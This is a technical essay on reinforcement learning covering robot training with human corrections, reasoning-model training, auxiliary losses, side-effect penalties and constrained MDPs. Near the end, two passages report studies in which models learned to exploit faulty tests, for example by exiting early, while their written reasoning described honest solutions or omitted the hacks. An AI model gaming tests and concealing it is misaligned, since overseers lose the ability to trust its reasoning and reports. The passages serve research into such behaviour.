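1. A person operates the robot to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on them then supplies the reward, 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
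2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises, learning from equal amounts of human data and its own experience.
4. When the robot gets stuck, the person takes over briefly with a 3D mouse, less and less often as the robot improves.

The tasks included inserting memory into a motherboard, fitting a timing belt and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. HIL-SERL succeeded in every test trial, usually after one to two and a half hours of training. The imitation policies averaged a 49.7% success rate. On most tasks, they were trained with a version of DAgger, using as many episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections. The difference therefore came mainly from how the robot used the human data rather than how much it had.

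HIL-SERL was also 1.8 times faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task on average instead of 9.6. The demonstrations didn't have to show this speed, because it comes from discounting, which also makes reaching the target in six steps worth more than reaching it in eight.

Reinforcement learning still needed human input, and never succeeded on the three tasks where Luo and colleagues removed it. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot always flipped an object in a pan, inserted a memory module 48% of the time and never assembled a car dashboard. As with DAgger, corrections help because they cover the situations the robot's own mistakes lead to.

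The classifier is the obvious weak point, because a robot that finds a way to fool it gets full reward for a failure. Luo and colleagues collected extra examples to correct the classifier's mistakes, and it was generally more than 95% accurate on their evaluation data.

HIL-SERL trains a small policy for each task. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence applied a related idea, which they called RECAP, to a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. The robot loses 1 point per step and many more if it fails, so the return of a successful attempt is minus the number of steps it took. A value network learns to predict the return.

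RECAP then calculates the *advantage* of each action, which is how much better things went than the value network had predicted:

advantage = rewards over the next few steps + value afterwards − value before

Suppose the network estimates that the character is ten steps from the target. If it estimates five more steps after the character has taken three, the advantage is −3 − 5 + 10 = 2, so the character has made better progress than expected. If the estimate is still nine, the advantage is −2.

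The policy trains by supervised learning on demonstrations, corrections, successes and failures. A text label marks each action's advantage as positive if it is above a threshold for the task and negative otherwise, except that human corrections are always labeled positive. The policy therefore learns to imitate both good and bad actions and to tell them apart. When the robot works on its own, the policy is given the positive label so that it produces the better actions.

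Amin and colleagues started from a model that had already learned the tasks from demonstrations. Practice more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final policies succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry, and one made espresso for 13 hours straight.

Two of the experiments separate the effect of reward from that of corrections. In one, the robot made 50% more successful folds of T-shirts and shorts per hour after two rounds of practice without human corrections. In the other, the robot at first often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, again without corrections or new demonstrations, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. To fix this by cloning, a person would have had to record more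 correct folds and hope that they outweighed the bad habit.

People still have to judge the attempts, step in and reset the scene. The robot also mostly explores variations on what it already does, so it needs reasonable demonstrations to start with.

*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reduces some of these drawbacks. It trained a robot policy on 40 to 200 demonstrations per task, then improved it with feedback from a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. Average success on four real tasks rose from 43.4% to 75.1%. Success reached 100% on a task with a rubber duck, up from 95%, but only 48.9% on pushing a T-shaped block into place, up from 23.3%.

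*ReF-HIL* (2026) keeps HIL-SERL's combination of 20 demonstrations and live corrections, but shapes the value network around the actions people chose, to learn more from each correction. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) points out that this family of methods still uses reinforcement learning for the whole task, including parts that may not need it, and doesn't explicitly prepare the robot for changes in what it sees.

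### Language models

Developers of language models use the same sequence. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns by behavioural cloning from example answers, often written by people or by another model. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the loss is the same −log π(a | s) as for the player's moves. A model trained this way on worked solutions to maths problems learns the unnecessary steps in them as well as the methods.

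Reinforcement learning can then reward the model for correct answers, however it reaches them. This is easiest in maths and programming, where software can compare the final answer with a known one or run the code against tests. Developers often add an auxiliary objective that penalises the model for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version.

*DeepSeek-R1*, published by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, compares two models built on the same base model, one trained with demonstrations at the start and one without. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the one without, went straight to reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. It saw no worked solutions at this stage, although the base model had already learned from a huge amount of human text. It became very good at competition maths and learned to write long chains of reasoning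 in which it checked its own work.

But its reasoning was hard to read and often switched between languages. Nothing in the reward discouraged this, since an answer reached in a mixture of English and Chinese is just as correct.

To train DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language, fine-tuned the model again on a much larger set of examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. The resulting model's output was much easier to read, and it followed instructions better.

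In DeepSeek's later breakdown of the stages, the model did worse at competition maths than R1-Zero after training on the small set of demonstrations alone. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the lost accuracy, and the finished model did slightly better than R1-Zero. Because R1 also went through other stages, its final accuracy can't be credited to the demonstrations alone. Their clearest contribution was to the style of the reasoning, which the answer checker didn't measure. The reward for using one language made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered accuracy.

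DeepSeek also chose not to use a neural network to judge R1-Zero's reasoning, because R1-Zero might learn to exploit that network during long training. An automatic answer checker is harder to exploit, but it works only for tasks with checkable answers.

Many tasks, such as writing poetry, have plenty of expert answers but no way to check whether a new answer is correct. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) adapts adversarial imitation to train a model to reason on such tasks. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer. A second model, the critic, is given this answer alongside an expert's and has to identify the expert's. The critic is rewarded for choosing correctly, and the first model is rewarded when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's.

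The demonstrations contain only answers, so the model has to learn what kind of reasoning leads to them. This differs from fine-tuning on worked solutions, where the model also copies the reasoning. On a number puzzle, maths problems and poetry, the method outperformed other training methods that don't use a checker.

However, it again limits the answers themselves to the teacher's level. The critic learns to spot any consistent difference from the expert, so it would pick out a poem that was noticeably better than the expert's as easily as one that was worse.

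## When do auxiliary tasks help, and when do they change what the agent does?

*Auxiliary tasks*, the extra predictions or behaviours that an agent trains on, let it learn even from steps that earn no reward. The character can check a prediction about lava a moment later, for example, without a teacher. Designers usually combine these tasks with the main objective as a weighted sum:

L(θ) = L_main(θ) + λ₁L₁(θ) + λ₂L₂(θ) + …

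Here θ is the network's parameters, L_main is the reinforcement learning algorithm's loss, L₁ and L₂ are auxiliary losses, and the designer chooses the weights λ.

### Three additions with the same name

Researchers use "auxiliary" for three things. A *prediction loss* trains an extra output of the network, such as the probability of lava ahead. The agent never acts on this output, which affects behaviour only through the layers it shares with the policy. A *policy loss* directly pushes the agent's actions towards a property such as predictability. An *added reward* changes the agent's reward at each step, and therefore its return.

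They differ in whether they can change which policy is best:

| Addition | With an unlimited network | With a limited network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | No | Yes |
| Policy loss | Yes, unless a best policy already behaves that way | Yes |
| Added reward | Yes, except in special cases such as potential-based shaping | Yes |

A small example shows why capacity matters for prediction losses. Suppose the shared layers pass on a single number, and each output can only multiply that number by a weight. There may or may not be lava ahead, and the wall may be red or blue. Each fact is coded as +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally likely. The main task requires knowing whether there is lava, and the auxiliary task is to predict the wall's colour.

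If the single number passed on by the shared layers encodes the lava, the squared error is 0 on the main task and 1 on the colour, for a total loss of λ. If it encodes the colour, the total is 1. Mixtures give a loss between the two. The best network therefore encodes the lava when λ is 0.9, but when λ is 1.1 it encodes the wall's colour and discards all information about lava. If the shared layers can pass on two numbers, the network keeps both facts and λ makes no difference.

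A prediction loss can change which policy the agent learns even if it doesn't change which policy is optimal, and designers usually add one for this reason.

### UNREAL

The best-known agent with prediction losses is UNREAL, which Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*. It builds on A3C, a standard agent at the time, which takes images of the game as input and has a memory. UNREAL stores the agent's last 2,000 steps and uses them for three more kinds of training.

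*Pixel control* divides the centre of the image into a 20 by 20 grid. For each cell, the network learns which actions would change the cell's pixels the most over time, which makes 400 small reinforcement learning problems, each with its own reward. The agent never follows the resulting policies, but to estimate their returns, the network has to learn how the agent's actions affect the image.

In *reward prediction*, the network sees three consecutive frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. If only one step in 1,000 brings a reward, a network that always predicts zero is right 99.9% of the time and learns nothing useful. UNREAL therefore samples its examples so that half of them end in a reward. Training the value function on this biased sample would distort its estimates, but the reward predictor only shapes the shared layers, so the bias does no harm.

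*Value function replay* trains the ordinary value estimate again on stored steps. It adds no new question, only more practice on an old one.

Jaderberg and colleagues tested UNREAL on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a 3D game in which the agent collects fruit, finds its way through mazes or tags opponents. UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for A3C, and matched A3C's best performance in about a tenth of the steps. These averages cover only the three best training runs for each agent, so they overstate how well both typically perform. But UNREAL also did better across the whole range of training settings, so its advantage doesn't depend on choosing the right ones. On 57 Atari games, its mean score was 880% of the human level and its median 250%, so a few games with very high scores account for much of the mean.

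The researchers fixed two of the weights at 1, but they still had to search for the pixel control weight because pixels change by very different amounts in different games. They tried values between 0.01 and 0.1 in Labyrinth and between 0.0001 and 0.01 on Atari.

### Which predictions help?

On three maze levels, Jaderberg and colleagues found that learning to control changes in the pixels (pixel control) worked better than predicting those changes, and that predicting them worked better than reconstructing the image. Reconstruction sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than A3C with no auxiliary task. The researchers suspect that it put too much emphasis on irrelevant parts of the image, since objects that bring reward are rarely visible. The network in the example above also kept an irrelevant detail, the wall's colour.

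In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained their agent to predict distances, a task that suits mazes. From a colour image, the agent had to sort the distance at each of 64 points into one of eight bands. It also had to recognise whether it had been in the same place before.

Depth prediction raised the total reward over training, on the researchers' scale, from 37 to 82 in a large maze where the goal moved between episodes, and from 60 to 158 in a large maze with a fixed goal. Part of this gain was indirect, because depth prediction let the researchers remove a cap on rewards. Without depth prediction, the agent trained stably only if they capped each reward at 1, so it couldn't tell an apple worth 1 point from the goal worth 10.

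Mirowski and colleagues found that having an agent predict depth from the colour image worked better than giving it depth measurements as an input, even though the input provides more information. The agent has to learn from rare rewards how to use an extra input, whereas predicting depth trains the shared layers directly, with 64 correct answers at every step. Using depth as a prediction target also means that the finished agent does not need a depth sensor.

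In the large maze with moving goals, a simpler agent without depth prediction scored 57, and 90 after twice as many frames. That was still below the 103 that the agent with depth prediction scored in the shorter time. The two agents also differed in their memory and inputs, and both were still improving, so the comparison can't show whether the simpler agent would eventually have caught up.

More auxiliary tasks didn't always help. Adding place recognition and a second depth output lowered the score in that maze from 103 to 91. Adding UNREAL's reward prediction to depth prediction gave about the same result as depth prediction alone.

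*On the Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, a 2021 theoretical paper by Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, helps explain why some auxiliary tasks work better than others. It analyses how the shared layers change during training. Until the agent finds a reward, the correct value estimate is the same in every state, so learning to predict value doesn't train the network to tell states apart. Predicting the returns of many other rewards, even random ones, trains the shared layers to capture which states lead to which. The agent can then use this information when it first reaches the real reward.

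An agent's value function keeps changing as its policy improves. In *The Value-Improvement Path*, Dabney, Barreto and colleagues argue that a network that can still represent the values of its past policies will be better prepared to represent those of its next ones. They added representing past values as an auxiliary task to a standard Atari agent and roughly doubled its mean and median scores.

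Both explanations fit the ranking Jaderberg and colleagues found. Pixel control requires estimating long-term returns, which resemble the value function the agent needs, while reconstructing an image requires no knowledge of what happens next.

### When two losses pull in different directions

Each loss contributes a change to the shared parameters. Suppose there are only two parameters, and the main loss contributes (1, 0) while the auxiliary loss contributes (−1, 2). The sum is (0, 2), so the main task makes no progress on this step.

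*Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) proposes ignoring the auxiliary loss whenever its direction opposes the main one, which makes the change (1, 0). *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) removes only the part that conflicts. Without its −1, the auxiliary direction becomes (0, 2), and the sum is (1, 2), which helps both tasks. The published method treats all tasks equally and adjusts the main direction too, but a designer who cares only about the main task can leave its direction unchanged.

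These corrections may not be worth the trouble. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compares several such methods with a plain sum of the losses. With the usual techniques for stabilising training, the plain sum did as well or better in both supervised and reinforcement learning.

MR.Q, introduced by Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), avoids this conflict by separating the two kinds of training. One network learns to represent states and actions by predicting the reward, the representation of the next state and whether the episode will end. The value function and the policy use this representation, but training them doesn't change it, so the predictions replace the main loss in training the shared layers instead of adding to it. With the same settings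 throughout, MR.Q was competitive with other strong algorithms across 118 environments, from simulated robots to Atari games. However, if the representation leaves out something the policy needs, the return can't correct it.

### Practising with other rewards

Another recent method gets its auxiliary tasks from the reward function. Many rewards add up several measurable parts, such as progress, speed and energy use. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) have the agent act under the normal reward and store the parts separately. About half of the training updates use the normal reward, and the rest multiply each part's weight by a random factor between 0.25 and 4. The network receives the current weights as an input.

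On the lava map, the same recorded step into lava could count as −1 in one update and −3 in another, so the agent learns how the best behaviour depends on the penalty without taking extra steps in the game.

On 23 simulated control tasks, this improved performance under the normal reward by around 10%. A variant reused the rewards of related tasks. For example, a simulated dog learning to run also learned from the rewards for standing and walking. On four tasks with the dog, the variant matched the performance of a strong agent that already trained on all four together, using less than half as much experience.

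When Nauman and colleagues stopped telling the agent which reward applied, performance dropped significantly, as we would expect from the weighted sum. An agent that knows the current reward can learn a separate behaviour for each one, so the extra rewards act like prediction losses and leave the best policy for the normal reward unchanged. Without that knowledge, the agent has to find one behaviour for the whole mixture of rewards.

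### Teammates that can predict each other

Policy losses are meant to change behaviour. *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Barde and colleagues, 2019) uses them to help teams of agents cooperate. Agents that explore independently may almost never try the right actions at the same moment. For instance, if two agents each control one wheel of a vehicle, the vehicle moves only when both choose the same direction.

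Their first method, *TeamReg*, has each agent predict its teammates' actions from what it can see. The objective for agent i is

J = J_return + λ₁ × (how well i predicts its teammates) + λ₂ × (how well its teammates predict i)

The λ₁ and λ₂ terms both use the squared difference between the predicted and actual actions. The λ₁ term is a prediction loss, while the λ₂ term is a policy loss because an agent can raise it by acting more predictably.

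The second method, *CoachReg*, gives each agent four sub-policies. During training, a "coach" network receives every agent's observations and picks one sub-policy for the whole team. Each agent learns to predict the coach's choice from its own observations. After training, the coach is removed, and the agents can switch tactics together without communicating.

Roy and colleagues tested both methods on four tasks with sparse rewards:

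- In Spread, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding.
- In Bounce, two agents joined by a spring have to bounce a falling ball towards a target.
- In Chase, two agents have to trap a faster prey.
- In Compromise, two agents joined by a spring each earn 10 for reaching their own landmark, which then moves.

Every method got the same search over 50 combinations of settings, followed by ten training runs with the best one. The average returns were:

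| Task | Standard agents | With prediction only (λ₂ = 0) | TeamReg | CoachReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 159 | 183 | 216 | 210 |
| Bounce | 4.0 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| Chase | 834 | 946 | 917 | 949 |
| Compromise | 18.1 | 12.9 | 8.8 | 31.1 |

CoachReg performed best overall. It was the only method to score with any reliability in a football game with three attackers, though its average return there was only 0.088. Its success on Spread probably didn't come from synchronised switching, since agents that chose among sub-policies without a coach scored 221. TeamReg's gain on Bounce is uncertain because the results varied a lot between runs.

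On Spread, the agents' predictions of each other got worse again once they started to master the task. As the reward influenced them more, they gave up some predictability to earn more reward. Being predictable had helped them find a good strategy but wasn't part of it.

In Compromise, the only one of the four tasks in which the agents don't share their rewards, agents trained with TeamReg earned less than half as much reward as the standard agents. A good pair goes to one landmark and then the other. With TeamReg, one agent often dragged the other around and visited only its own landmark. The dragged agent was easy to predict, so it did well on the auxiliary objective while neglecting its own goal.

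This arrangement didn't last, because the dragged agent sometimes passed over its own landmark by chance, eventually learned what earned reward, and started pulling back. The dominant agent had never learned to compromise, so its return collapsed and the pair's average return fell.

All the runs with a large imbalance between the two agents had a high λ₂, which strongly suggests that the pressure to be predictable caused the imbalance. But agents with λ₂ at zero also did worse than the standard agents (12.9 against 18.1), so a pure prediction loss can evidently do harm too.

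### Rewards that discourage side effects

Roy introduces auxiliary tasks as extra signals that help agents discover good policies, so they are mainly a tool for efficiency. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) uses auxiliary rewards for alignment instead. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020) for cases where the designer forgot to include something in the reward. For example, an agent that destroys a bridge on its way to the target may earn full reward, and correcting the reward function afterwards won't repair the bridge.

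AUP gives the agent a list of N other rewards and has it estimate how much of each it could still earn. It then penalises actions that change these amounts:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/N) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could get on auxiliary reward i after taking action a, and "nothing" means standing still for that step. The agent only tries to keep its ability to earn the auxiliary rewards about the same, not to earn them.

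Suppose the short route to the target takes four steps and crosses a rope bridge that collapses on the second, while a detour takes six steps and damages nothing. With +10 for the target and γ at 0.9, the short route earns 7.29 and the detour 5.90. The only auxiliary reward is for reaching a room on the other side of the map, and losing the bridge cuts its attainable return from 8 to 2. With λ at 0.5, the penalty for the collapse is 3, or 2.7 after discounting. This lowers the short route's value to 4.59, so the character takes the detour. The calculation omits the small penalties that ordinary steps incur by moving the character nearer to some places and further from others.

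The designer didn't even have to know that the bridge was there. Turner and colleagues found that the auxiliary rewards could be random and still make the agent cautious, because breaking things tends to limit what an agent can do in general. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested the idea in SafeLife, a much more complicated game. Patterns of living cells fill the game's map, and a careless agent destroys them. With one randomly generated auxiliary reward, the agent still completed its task and avoided many side effects.

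AUP still depends on a well-chosen weight, λ. In the bridge example, the character goes back to the short route if λ is below about 0.26, and hardly does anything if λ is too high. The penalty also applies to increases in the agent's ability to earn auxiliary rewards, so an agent may avoid picking up a useful key. Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline either, since a car that does nothing on a motorway will crash. Finally, AUP protects only what the auxiliary rewards depend on. If they depend only on how easily the character can reach each room, it might still trample the flowers.

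### Staying close to a reference model

The penalty that keeps a language model close to its fine-tuned version, the *reference model*, has a standard form. If r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, the objective is

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different the two models' answers are. It is zero if both models give each answer the same probability.

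This penalty moves the optimum even with an unlimited network. The best policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, and B earns 1 point more. Without the penalty, the best policy always gives B. With β at 1 it gives B 23% of the time, with β at 0.5 it does so 45% of the time, and with β at 0.1 almost always. An answer that the reference model would never give stays at zero, whatever its reward.

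A designer may want this when the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences. That model is most reliable for answers like those it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the policy near them. But the formula depends only on the size of the reward, so the penalty holds B back equally whether B is a better answer or exploits a flaw in the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that the penalty didn't measurably improve true quality at a given distance from the reference model and worked much like stopping the training early.

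Some recent methods for training reasoning models omit the KL penalty because these models need to move a long way from where they started. The penalty can also make a model's written reasoning misleading. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained open models on programming problems with faulty tests, which a program could pass by, for example, exiting before they ran. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they report that models trained with a KL penalty still learned to exploit the tests, but their reasoning more often described solving the problem properly while the code did something else. One possible explanation is that reasoning openly about a cheat takes many words that the reference model would rarely write, so leaving them out reduces the penalty without lowering the reward.

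### Training pressure on the model's reasoning

Google found a similar effect in a small run where training put pressure directly on the model's written reasoning. The run wasn't part of any production model.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, features of the model's solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common, while words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, which made the model seem to be improving if judged by its reasoning alone. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from about 11.2% to about 36.4%.

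If the number of hacks grew in proportion to those features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who relied on the reasoning to catch hacks would have missed about four times as many by the end as at the start.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. The pressure on the reasoning, rather than reinforcement learning in general, therefore probably caused the drop in mentions. A model can respond to such pressure by hacking less or by writing about it less, and the model trained under it learned to do the second.

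## What can a constraint say that a penalty cannot?

Nearly every method so far requires the designer to choose a weight. The lava penalty, the λ on an auxiliary loss and the β that keeps a language model near its reference model all set how much of one thing the agent should give up for another. Designers often know instead how much lava they are willing to accept, and a constraint lets them set that amount directly.

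### A limit instead of a weight

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds one or more *cost functions* to an ordinary Markov decision process. Roy and colleagues take the definition from a 1999 book by Altman. Each cost function C produces a number after every step. The expected total of these numbers, J_C(π), has the same formula as the expected return, with C in place of R.

The designer sets a *threshold* d for each cost. With K costs, the problem is to

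maximise J_R(π) subject to J_Cₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for k = 1, …, K

where J_R is the expected return. A policy that meets all the limits is *feasible*, and the best policy is the feasible one with the highest return. A policy that breaks a limit is out, however much reward it earns, and a policy that stays far below the limit gets no credit for doing so.

Suppose the map has a fast route that earns 10 and always touches lava, and a safe route that earns 4 and never does. The cost is 1 for an episode in which the character touches lava and 0 for any other, without discounting. The threshold is 0.25, so the character may touch lava in at most a quarter of episodes. If it takes the fast route with probability p, then

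expected return = 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p

expected cost = p

The return rises with p, so the best feasible policy takes the fast route a quarter of the time and earns 5.5.

If a fixed penalty of w for touching lava replaces the limit, no value of w singles out the policy the designer wants. The expected return becomes 4 + (6 − w)p. If w is 5, the return rises with p, so the agent always goes fast. If w is 7, the return falls as p rises, so the agent always takes the safe route. If w is exactly 6, p drops out of the formula and every mixture has an expected return of 4. The wanted policy is then optimal, but so is running through lava every time.

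### Finding the weight during training

The usual way to solve a constrained problem combines the return and the constraint in one expression, the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The weight λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. For the two routes, L is 4 + 6p − λ(p − 0.25).

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks a nonnegative λ to make L as small as possible. If p is below 0.25, the bracket is negative, so the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves the plain return. If p is above 0.25, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest return among those that respect the limit, which is also the solution to the original problem.

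In practice, the policy and the multiplier take turns:

1. Train the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward R(s, a) − λC(s, a).
2. Play some episodes and measure the average cost.
3. Set λ to max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d)).
4. Repeat.

The threshold d doesn't appear in step 1 because λd is the same for every policy. In step 3, λ grows while the character touches too much lava and shrinks while it stays under the threshold, so reward regains weight in the policy's training. The maximum keeps λ from going negative, which would reward touching lava. The step size η controls how fast λ changes.

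Let λ start at 0 and η be 1. Suppose the character learns the best policy in every round and takes the safe route in a tie:

| Round | λ | Route | Cost minus limit | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | +0.75 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 5.25 | Fast | +0.75 | 6.00 |
| 9 | 6.00 | Safe | −0.25 | 5.75 |
| 10 | 5.75 | Fast | +0.75 | 6.50 |
| 11 | 6.50 | Safe | −0.25 | 6.25 |
| 12 | 6.25 | Safe | −0.25 | 6.00 |

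The character takes the fast route in all of the first eight rounds. Round 13 starts with the multiplier at 6.00 again, so the last four rows repeat forever. In each cycle, the character takes the fast route once and the safe route three times, which gives lava in exactly 25% of episodes and an average return of 5.5. The multiplier hovers around 6 because that is the rate at which loosening the limit would raise the return, or 0.06 for each additional percent of episodes in which lava is allowed.

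But no single round produces the right policy. The character always burns under the policy from round 10 and never takes the fast route under the policy from round 11.

Real training changes the policy gradually, so it matters whether the policy or the multiplier changes faster. Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) simulates a problem with one state and two actions. When the multiplier changed faster, the policy settled on the right mixture after some oscillation. When the policy changed faster, it kept swinging between its extremes. According to the post, nearly all the papers that used two speeds had made the policy the faster one.

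### A limit on the average

A constraint of this kind limits the expected cost, so it guarantees little about any particular episode. Over four episodes, the best policy in the example has a 26% chance of touching lava at least twice. If the cost counts steps in lava, a single episode can exceed the limit by even more. A limit of five steps per episode allows a character to spend 100 steps in lava in one of every 20 episodes and none in the other 19.

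A designer who means "never" can set the threshold to zero, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it practically always is zero. A rule such as "no more than five lava steps in any episode" takes a different design. The state has to include the remaining budget z, or the policy can't know when to stop. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a version by Sootla and colleagues from 2022, in which the agent receives

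R(s, a) if z ≥ 0, and −∞ if z < 0

The agent then loses more by exceeding the budget than it could gain. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) also combines a running total with a penalty, and in its grid-world experiment the agent needed both to perform well within the limit. So a penalty can enforce a strict limit on every episode, as long as the agent can see how much of the budget it has used.

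### A policy that flips a coin

Every ordinary Markov decision process of the kind considered here has a best policy that always makes the same choice in the same state. Adding constraints removes this guarantee. If the character at the fork isn't allowed to randomise, only the safe route is feasible, and the return falls from 5.5 to 4.

*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves, for long-run averages, that a problem with K constraints never requires randomising in more than K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* has a similar result for discounted rewards. With one limit on lava, for example, the character has to choose randomly at only one fork, however large the map.

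Even a single random choice may be hard to defend. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the example of autonomous driving, where somebody may have to explain a particular decision. But ruling out randomness makes the problem harder to solve. Even checking whether any non-random policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on all large cases. To prove this, the post gives a reward of 1 each time the agent leaves its starting place on a map of N places, and requires a return of exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ). A non-random agent gets this return only if it comes back every N steps, having visited every place once. Deciding whether such a tour exists is already known to be NP-hard.

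The best choice at the fork also depends on where other episodes begin. If half of all episodes start beyond the lava, and the constraint allows the fast route in at most 25% of all episodes, the character can take it in half of the episodes that start at the fork. Without a constraint, the other episodes would not affect the best choice.

### Can one reward express every task?

Rich Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. Constrained problems are one of several challenges to it.

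The hypothesis is easy to confirm for some tasks. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if the designer wants a particular policy that always makes the same choice in the same state, a reward of +1 for doing what that policy would do and −1 for anything else is enough. But writing this reward requires already having the policy. This approach also doesn't help with the two routes, because any reward under which the 25% mixture is best makes a pure route equally good.

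*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies tasks with more than one acceptable policy, and rankings of policies or trajectories. It considers only *Markov* rewards, which depend on the current step and not on earlier ones. No such reward can express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the character's position, because four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no Markov reward makes exactly those four the best.

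To see why, suppose the character passes only two junctions and should turn left at one and right at the other, in either order. The return is the sum of one reward from each junction, so the returns of left-right and right-left add up to the same total as those of left-left and right-right. If the two acceptable policies tie for best, the two unacceptable ones must tie with them.

Abel and colleagues also gave an algorithm that takes a finite environment and a task and either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states, and in nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Such failures therefore also occur outside contrived examples, although random sets of policies may not resemble what designers want.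 They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward on each of several maps but no single reward that works on all of them.

Memory solves the junction problem. If the state includes which way the character turned first, the designer can reward the opposite turn at the second junction. This suggests asking what a preference must be like for a Markov reward to exist at all, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, answered that question. They start from preferences between *prospects*, meaning probability distributions over what might happen. A Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent the preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

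- Any two prospects are comparable, though they can tie.
- If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Mixing A and B with the same chance of C leaves their order unchanged (*independence*).
- If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B (*continuity*).
- Putting the same step in front of A and B multiplies the gap between them by that step's discount factor.

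The junction task violates the last condition, because the better turn at the second junction depends on the first turn. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained problems can violate independence and continuity, and the two routes violate both.

The designer's preferences can violate independence. The designer prefers "always safe" to "always fast" because only the safe route meets the limit. Suppose each option is then mixed with a 75% chance of the safe route. The first mixture is still always safe and earns 4. The second takes the fast route a quarter of the time, which the limit allows, and earns 5.5. The designer now prefers the second mixture, which reverses the original preference.

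To check continuity, let A be the 25% mixture, B the safe route and C the fast route, which the designer ranks in that order. A alone is better than B, but adding any chance of C to A exceeds the limit and makes the gamble worse than B. No mixture of A and C is therefore exactly as good as B.

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the designer is being unreasonable, since few people really think that lava in 25% of episodes is fine and lava in 26% is unacceptable at any return. On this view, the limit is a rough stand-in for a penalty that the designer hasn't worked out. That seems right for some limits, but others, such as a legal maximum, come from outside, and the designer has no penalty to work out. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the hypothesis means rejecting goals that can't be compared or measured on one scale, and suggests staying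 open to other ways of describing goals.

Roy and colleagues make the more practical objection that even if a suitable reward exists for every task, it may be too complicated for anyone to write.

### Putting the multiplier in the state

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a guard who patrols a corridor and two rooms. From the corridor, the guard must enter one of the rooms, and from a room, the guard can stay or return to the corridor. The guard must spend at least a third of the time in each room and as much of the rest as possible in the corridor. The guard can do this optimally by flipping a coin at every step to choose between the two available moves.

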